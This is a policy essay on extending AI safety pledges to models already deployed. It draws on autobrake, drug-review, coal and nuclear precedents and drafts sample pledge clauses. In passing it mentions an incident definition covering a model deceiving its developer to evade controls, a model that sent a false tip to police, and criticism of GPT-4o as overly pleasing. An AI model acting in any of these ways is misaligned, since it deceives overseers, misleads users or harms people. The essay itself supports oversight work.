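In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all the new cars and light trucks they built for the US market. The system brakes when it detects that a crash is likely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), brokered the deal. The carmakers reported their progress every year, according to IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target*.

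Four carmakers had kept the promise to fit automatic emergency braking to more than 95% of the vehicles they built in a year by 2019. Ten had done so by August 2020, but five others were still fitting it to fewer than half of their vehicles (IIHS, *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, 2020). Stellantis went from 43% to more than 95% in one year (IIHS, *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*, 2022). The last five carmakers reached the target in the production year that ended in August 2023 (IIHS, *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, 2023).

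This is a much better record than the chemical companies', though the technical standard was modest. According to *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles* in Automotive Fleet, a car passed if it slowed by at least 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both. The annual figures probably also helped, because anyone could see which companies were behind.

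The pledge did not apply to cars already on the road, and it set no date by which every car in use would have automatic braking. Suppose drivers replace one car in fifteen each year and always scrap the oldest first. Even if every car built from September 2022 had the system, the last of the earlier cars would not be scrapped until 2037. The actual timing will differ, because many earlier cars already had the system and some drivers keep a car for much longer than fifteen years. NHTSA later began work on a binding rule, also for new vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Fifteen Automakers Reach Automatic Braking Goals this Year* (2022).

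Carmakers had a good reason not to add automatic brakes to older cars that weren't designed for them. They would have had to install sensors in each car and connect them to its braking system. The developer of a hosted model, however, can protect every user at once by putting a new filter in front of an old model. It also decides when to retire its old models. GPT-4o, for example, is due to be retired less than three years after its release.

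An open-weight model is more like a car, because the developer can't improve the copies other people hold. The problem is in some ways worse than with cars, because a downloaded model doesn't wear out and may have no traceable owner, whereas a carmaker can write to registered owners about a fault.

### Medicines: testing old products against a new standard

From 1938, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but they didn't have to show that it worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962 and told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to evaluate the effectiveness of drugs the agency had approved only for safety.

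About 4,000 of those drugs were still on sale, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, a short history of the review. The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up thirty panels of six experts each. Between June 1966 and June 1969, the panels studied the companies' evidence on about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. They found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

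The FDA has spent decades reviewing drugs that were already on sale when a 1962 law began requiring proof that drugs work. *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*, an encyclopedia article on Knowledge (XXG), gives the results for 3,443 of these products as of 1984, 22 years after the law passed. The FDA had found 2,225 effective and 1,051 (about 31%) ineffective, and 167 were still pending. A few cases were still open in August 2022. Under FDA policy, a drug may stay on the market until its case is decided.

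That policy let companies keep selling drugs that didn't work, some for many years. But if the FDA had banned every old drug until its maker proved it worked, patients would have lost access to more than 2,000 products that later passed.

The review imposed a continuing duty, and a pledge could do the same for AI models. Nobody punished a company for having sold an unproven drug in 1955, but the company needed evidence that the drug worked to keep selling it. The timing would have to be very different for AI, because the expert panels alone took three years, which is longer than GPT-4o's planned time in service. If a hosted model could stay on sale during a review that long, its developer would often retire it before the review ended, which would in effect exempt the model.

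AI developers can work faster than the drug panels did, at least on some questions, because software can run many of the tests. They also have a better option when a product passes for some uses and fails for others. The FDA could withdraw approval for one use, but a doctor might still prescribe the drug for it. The developer of a hosted model can block a dangerous use, at least for most users, without shutting down the rest of the service.

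The comparison does not hold for open-weight models. When the FDA orders a drug off the market, the remaining pills run out or expire, but downloaded weights remain usable indefinitely.

### Coal plants: what an exemption costs

New Source Review, a programme that grew out of the Clean Air Act of 1970, made companies install expensive pollution controls on new coal plants but exempted existing ones. Economists call this grandfathering, and they have long worried that it encourages owners to keep old plants open.

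A simplified example shows why. Suppose a new plant would cost its owner $50 million a year, including construction. The old plant costs $40 million to run this year, and that cost rises by $2 million each year as it ages. The owner will replace the old plant after five years, when the two costs are equal. Now suppose the law requires pollution controls costing $10 million a year, but only on new plants. A new plant would then cost $60 million a year, so the owner would wait ten years instead of five. If the law also required the controls on the old plant, at the same cost, both plants would cost $10 million more a year and the owner would again replace the old one after five years.

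As a result, pollution can stay higher for a while than it would have without the law. Suppose the old plant emits 10 units of sulphur dioxide a year, a new plant without controls emits 8, and a new plant with controls emits 1. Without the law, emissions would have fallen to 8 after five years, but with it they stay at 10 for another five years and then fall to 1. In this example, the law does more good than harm in the long run, but more expensive controls would postpone the benefit further.

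Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) describe both effects in their study of New Source Review, and add that owners may run old plants harder because replacing them has become more expensive. They also note that an upgraded plant could lose its exemption and count as new, which gave owners a reason not to upgrade.

The exemption probably kept some plants running longer, but it is hard to say how much longer. In *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016), the legal scholars Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke argue that it discouraged companies from updating or replacing their plants, and that this is why the Act fell short of its health goals. *Still your grandfather’s boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) uses data on state sulphur dioxide rules to study how the exemption affected the use, retirement and emissions of coal boilers. It warns that treating old and new units differently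 "can induce significant biases".

American coal plants retire at about 50 years old on average, and the fleet's capacity-weighted average age was 43 in 2021, according to E&E News' *What EPA’s carbon rule means for the highest-emitting coal plants*. These ages fit the theory that the exemption kept old plants open longer, but they don't show when owners would have closed the plants without it. Strict rules for new coal plants may also have pushed some investors towards cleaner gas, which would have offset part of the harm.

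Some rules did apply to old plants, and complying could be expensive for them. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* finds that, in areas the government had declared in breach of its air quality standards, coal plants built before 1963 became 20% less productive, while those built later were unaffected. The difference seems to come from an earlier Clean Air Act, passed in 1963. The government barely enforced it, but utilities could see from it that stricter rules were coming and design their next plants accordingly.

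A voluntary AI pledge might give developers similar advance notice. A developer that expects to have duties for its older models can keep better training records and design filters that work with more than one model. This would help most with open-weight models, since the developer has to make its lasting choices before release.

A pledge limited to new models also gives a developer some reason to keep selling an old one. This effect is probably weaker for hosted models than it was for coal, because competitors' launches push developers to replace models quickly and each old model takes up computing capacity that a newer one could use. The upgrade problem is more worrying, and Article 111 of the EU AI Act already creates it for high-risk systems.

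Users of open-weight models decide when to switch to a newer one. Someone who wants few safeguards may prefer an old model, and storing the files costs almost nothing. Ending an exemption for the developer would do little to persuade that person to switch.

### Nuclear plants: when is a change worth its cost?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides which new requirements to apply to existing reactors under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* rule. A reactor's first licence can last 40 years, and engineers learn a lot about accidents in that time. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new requirement, or a new reading of an old one, after the plant has received its permit or licence.

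A proposed backfit generally must bring a "substantial increase" in the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs. The commission has to do the analysis, so the plant's owner doesn't have to prove that the change is unnecessary. The commission considers, among other things, the risk of a release of radioactive material, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of installation and of shutting the plant down, whether the change would make the plant more complicated to run, and whether the plant's age or design makes the change less practical.

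The benefits don't have to be expressed in numbers. In a list of past decisions, the NRC counts part of a 2011 rule on emergency preparedness as a substantial safety improvement that justified its cost. Better preparation reduced the risk that people near a reactor would be exposed to radiation, although the rule did not make damage to the reactor's core less likely.

The commission can skip the cost test in three situations. It must order any change that is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. It can also raise the level of protection that counts as adequate. And it can make a plant comply with its licence, the commission's rules and orders, or the owner's own written commitments. The commission still has to document its reasons, though in an emergency it can act first and document them later. If there are several ways to comply, the owner can ordinarily choose between them.

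Because the commission decides on each change separately, the rule has no overall compliance rate to compare with those of the chemical and car pledges. In July 2026 the commission proposed making some changes harder to order. It would raise the threshold for design changes during construction, partly by no longer accepting greater standardisation as a reason to modify a certified design, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, was aiming for a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

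Suppose a regulator applied the backfit test to a two-year-old hosted model that had no filter for questions about biological weapons. If the model was unsafe without the filter, the developer would have to add one regardless of cost. If the model was already adequately safe, the regulator would weigh the extra safety against the engineering work, added computing costs and legitimate questions the filter would block. It would also weigh the disruption to customers such as the hospital, but that disruption would not automatically rule out the change.

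The main difficulty is that nobody has agreed on what "adequate protection" means for an AI model. Nuclear engineers can estimate how likely a reactor core is to be damaged, while AI companies struggle to tell whether a model has crossed their own capability thresholds. The rule that a regulator can order only "substantial" improvements also suits reactors better than hosted models. It spares a plant from shutting down for a minor improvement, but it would also prevent a regulator from ordering small improvements to a hosted model, which a developer can often make cheaply and for everyone at once.

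For an open-weight model, the result of the test would depend heavily on who had to act. Ordering the developer to publish a corrected version would cost little but might also achieve little, since users could keep using the old one. Ordering a large cloud company to add a filter to the copy it runs for customers might well pass the test.

The exception for written commitments is the part of the rule most relevant to pledges. If a reactor's owner has promised in writing to make a change, the commission can hold it to the promise without showing that the benefits justify the cost. California's SB 53 comes fairly close to this for large AI developers' safety frameworks, but not for public pledges in general. Giving a regulator the same power over all public pledges would make pledges on existing models worth more, but it might also make companies reluctant to sign them, because they could no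 longer argue later that a change was too expensive.

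## What would a pledge covering existing models have to say?

A pledge on existing models has to specify details that a launch-only pledge can omit, such as which models it covers, which ones each developer assesses first and when it must assess them again. The sample clauses below are invented and assume that several developers sign on 1 January. "Assessing" a model means testing it for severe risks, with the tools and safeguards it has now, and publishing the results.

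### Which models does the company still serve?

> We will publish a list of every model that anyone outside our company can use through us or a partner, with each model's release and planned retirement dates. We will update the list within a week of any change.

This would take developers very little work. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models and two more that it still served but planned to retire. OpenAI publishes a similar table of upcoming shutdowns.

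The list could easily miss models that run outside the developer's standard service. Amazon and Google run some Claude models on their own platforms and set the retirement dates themselves. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its official shutdown. Outsiders would struggle to notice if a developer left these models out.

### A deadline shorter than a model's life

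> By 30 June, we will assess every model on the list or stop serving it.

If the catch-up date is too far away, a company can meet it by waiting until it retires its old models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses developers' published retirement dates to estimate how long 141 dated versions of text models stayed in service. The median was 16 months overall, with 18 for OpenAI, 16 for Anthropic, 11 for Mistral and 10 for Google. For versions still in service, the estimate treats their time in service so far as a minimum, because excluding them would understate how long versions last. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) describes a smaller census by Siddiqui, which found a median of 16.4 months for 22 retirements.

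*When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of software that depends on commercial models, cites trackers that show model lifespans falling from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, though a median that includes older models might not yet reflect a recent fall.

Some models last much longer. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4's removal from its API for 23 October 2026, more than three years after the July 2023 pledge exempted it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 lasted about 25 months.

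The EU's two-year catch-up period for older general-purpose models is longer than most models stay in use. A six-month deadline would apply to far more of them before they are retired. But a deadline alone doesn't set the order in which a company must bring its models into compliance, so it could leave the most dangerous one until just before the deadline.

### Eight models, two assessments a month

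> We will assess models in order of danger and use, starting with any model in the highest danger category, and publish our scores with reasons.

Suppose a developer serves eight hosted models and can assess two a month. It gives each model a danger score from 1 to 5, based on how much harm someone could do with the model as currently served, and a use score from 1 to 5, based on how many requests the model handles. It then multiplies the two scores.

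| Model | Age at signing | Danger | Use | Danger × use | Month assessed, oldest first | Month assessed, highest product first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 months | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 24 months | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 19 months | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 15 months | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 12 months | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 8 months | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 5 months | 4 | 5 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
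| H | 2 months | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 1 |

Model G, which runs the company's main chatbot, has the highest product. The developer would assess G in the first month if it worked in order of the product, but not until the fourth month if it worked in order of release.

The average wait for assessment, weighted by each model's product so that riskier models count more, is 202/65, or 3.1 months, in order of release and 117/65, or 1.8 months, in order of the product. Each numerator is the sum of every model's product multiplied by the month of its assessment, and 65 is the sum of the products.

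The sample clause doesn't rely on the product alone because of models like F, a specialist biology model. F has few customers, so its product is only 5 and it would wait until the third month, but a single customer could be enough to cause a disaster. Moving F to the front delays E and H by a month each and raises the weighted average wait to 2.0 months, which seems acceptable.

The developer would finish all eight in four months if it did nothing else. If it also launched and assessed one new model in the second month and another in the fourth, it would finish in the fifth month, still before the June deadline.

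The scores are the weak point because the developer has to estimate a model's danger before the assessment that is supposed to measure it. A model that the developer wrongly believes to be harmless will therefore be among the last assessed. The developer can reduce this problem by looking at what has changed since launch, such as new tools, missing filters and reports of harm. The product of the scores is also useful only for ranking models, since a use score of 5 might represent thousands of times as many requests as a score of 1.

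### Who knows how much people use a model?

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests data that governments could request, including the size of a model's user base and the total volume of requests. These two figures would be enough for a rough use score. Governments could also ask which industries use a model and how often applications give it tools such as web access, which would help with the danger score.

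Different companies hold different parts of this information. The host, which runs the model, can count requests. The company that makes an application knows more about what people do with it. OpenAI is the developer, host and application maker for ChatGPT, so it has access to all of this information. But when Microsoft hosts a Mistral model for another company's application, the information is split among three companies. Customers may also expect the host to keep their data private.

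Outsiders see very little of how released models are used, whom they affect and how companies monitor them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their flagship models. The average was 25% for usage data, 29% for the model's reach and impact, and 43% for monitoring after release. On usage data, Anthropic scored 60%, OpenAI 20% and Google 0%. Outsiders presumably know even less about models that are no longer flagships.

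An outsider therefore couldn't check most of the use scores in the example. Companies may reasonably want to keep exact figures from competitors, but they could publish broad ranges, such as one to ten million requests a day.

### What should reopen an assessment?

> We will reassess a model within 30 days if we give it a significant new ability, if credible tests suggest that it is more dangerous than we thought, or if it contributes to a serious incident or near miss. We will reassess it at least every six months in any case.

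There is no agreed list of events that should trigger a new evaluation of a model already in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 87 papers and three workshops held by the US standards agency NIST, lists this as an open question. Another is whether evaluations should stop once the developer deploys a more powerful model. Stopping then makes little sense if people are still using the old one.

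Companies need monitoring to know when a trigger has occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the several layers that developers typically use. Fast filters screen requests and answers in real time. Slower software then examines the conversations they flag, and periodic reviews of the logs look for patterns they missed. People still have to check many of the alerts, and they can't keep up if the filters are too sensitive.

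Software also misses many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents presumably include ordinary breakdowns, so the figure is only a rough guide to safety problems. But a monitor could miss a safety problem if, for example, the hospital's model misplaced a decimal point when summarising a toxicology report. The developer's filters would pass the summary as an ordinary medical answer, and only a doctor who knew the patient would notice the mistake.

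That doctor needs somewhere to report it, and the report has to identify the version of the model. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that six explicitly described reporting channels. Other companies may have channels that their policies don't mention.

A pledge would also have to define an incident. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident has to have caused harm, such as a death or major damage to property. If a pledge used that definition, the company could wait to report a problem until it had caused such harm. California's definition, which New York has adopted, also includes cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system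 for doing so in AI.

A company that monitors less will find fewer triggers. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents. The sample clause includes a six-month limit for this reason, and Anthropic's Risk Reports already follow a similar schedule.

### When a model fails

> If a model fails an assessment, we will restrict the dangerous use within 24 hours and withdraw the model within 30 days unless we can show that our safeguards keep the risk below the limit we published before the test.

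This clause sets deadlines but lets the company choose among filters, usage limits, retraining and the other steps available for a hosted model. It also requires the company to publish the limit for an acceptable result before the test, since the company would be tempted to accept a bad result afterwards.

But the company still decides whether the model has failed. The 30-day limit could also conflict with promises to customers. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, so it would need a safety exception like the one already in OpenAI's notice policy.

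### Models that other people can download

> We will test our own copy of every open-weight model we still offer and publish the results. If a model fails, we will stop offering it, warn users and ask the main hosting companies to stop serving it.

A pledge would need separate terms for hosted and open-weight models, because open-weight developers could not meet terms strict enough for everyone else. They may be unable to work out a use score, for example. Stein and colleagues point out that cloud companies have usage data when people rent servers to run a model, but that the data becomes difficult to collect at scale once people use their own hardware. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one download might serve one person or a million.

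Tracing incidents is also harder. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* discusses tracing a model through watermarks in its output. Watermarks might help with careless users, but a determined criminal could try to remove them. The clause also relies on the cooperation of hosting companies, which have no obligation to help the developer unless they have signed a pledge of their own.

### An outside check

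> An independent reviewer will choose a sample of our assessments, repeat the main tests and publish its findings without needing our approval.

Stan reports no deadline for the auditors hired under the September 2026 accord to finish their work. A pledge covering existing models would need one, because the models may be retired before the audits are complete.

Anthropic has a useful set of rules for choosing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Other companies could adopt these rules for reviews of their older models.

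It matters who chooses the sample, since a company would naturally offer its best work. Suppose the reviewer picks two of the eight assessments at random. If one was careless, the reviewer has a 25% chance of picking it. If three were careless, the chance of picking at least one rises to 64%. The reviewer should probably also check the most dangerous model every time.

Good reviewers may be hard to find. Organisations told NIST that they struggle to hire qualified experts, and one participant said that outside evaluations are often one-off. If eight developers all needed reviews in June, some reviews would probably be late or superficial.

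### When the company revises the pledge

> We will publish any change, with our reasons, 90 days before it takes effect. We will not weaken our duties towards a model already on the list unless the outside reviewer agrees that the new terms protect people at least as well.

Anthropic can publish a new version of its safety policy on the day it takes effect. Ninety days' notice would give customers and critics time to object. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken the goals in its safety roadmap, a separate set of targets, simply because it can't meet them. A pledge could turn this good principle into a firm rule.

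The rule shouldn't lock in old tests. If researchers find a better way to measure a model's skill at cyberattacks, the company should be able to switch to it, even for a model released years ago, so the clause lets the reviewer approve changes.

A company could still abandon the whole pledge, including the clause on revisions. A regulator could prevent that if it had the power to enforce written commitments, as nuclear regulators do. Without one, the 90 days would mainly give everyone else a warning.

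### Could a catch-up date backfire?

A company with many old models has a reason to put off signing until it has retired some of them. Setting the same deadline for everyone would largely remove the advantage of waiting. A company that signed in May would still have to finish its assessments by 30 June, and one that signed in January could also retire a model instead of assessing it. But a company with many old models might then never sign. The EPA could threaten chemical companies with compulsory tests, while an AI pledge would have to rely on customers and public pressure to get companies to sign.

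Companies might also withdraw useful models early, because an assessment could cost more than an old model still earns. Other researchers may then be unable to repeat studies that used those models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers and found that 41.6% involved a model with a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. A third of the papers that cited Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it.

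Ordinary users also lose something when a model is retired. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which studies the campaign to keep GPT-4o, argues that people build habits around one model that may not carry over to another, even if it can do the same tasks. But a popular model isn't necessarily safe. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a critic who saw the campaign as evidence that the model had become too good at pleasing people.

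A catch-up date would mostly bring forward withdrawals that were coming anyway. A pledge could soften the effect by requiring normal notice unless the model is dangerous. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, although its table shows only three for GPT-4o. The pledge should say that its own deadline isn't a safety reason for giving less notice, or companies could use it as an excuse.

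A more serious objection is that companies might test shallowly, which could leave people with false confidence in a model. A company could run a few automated tests on each model in June and announce that it had met the deadline. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the general problem that a measure tends to become less useful once people have to meet it as a target (Goodhart's law).

A pledge could openly require shorter assessments for less dangerous models, which would be better than requiring full assessments that are full in name only. In the example, F, G and H have danger scores of 4 or 5 and should get a full assessment, including expert attempts to defeat their safeguards. The other five could get a shorter one, as long as the company publishes which tests it left out.

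### When to leave an old model alone

There is a good case for not assessing some old models at all. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models around a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. OpenAI described a group of models it was retiring as having "declining usage". *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that models lose their economic value in roughly the first third of their time in service. This evidence strengthens the argument for spending testers' limited time on a model's successor.

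This argument works for a model that is not very dangerous and is actually about to be retired, but it works less well as a general exemption. People can keep using a model after its price collapses, and companies don't always retire models as soon as they could. Anthropic had said it would retire Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, no sooner than 15 October 2026. In early December it was still active, and Anthropic had not announced its retirement.

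A pledge could therefore exempt a model with a danger score of 3 or less if the company has announced a firm shutdown date within three months of signing. If the company postponed the shutdown, it would have to assess the model. In the example, the developer could announce that it will shut down A and D by the end of March. It could then skip assessing both and, if it launched nothing new in the meantime, finish assessing the other six by the same date.
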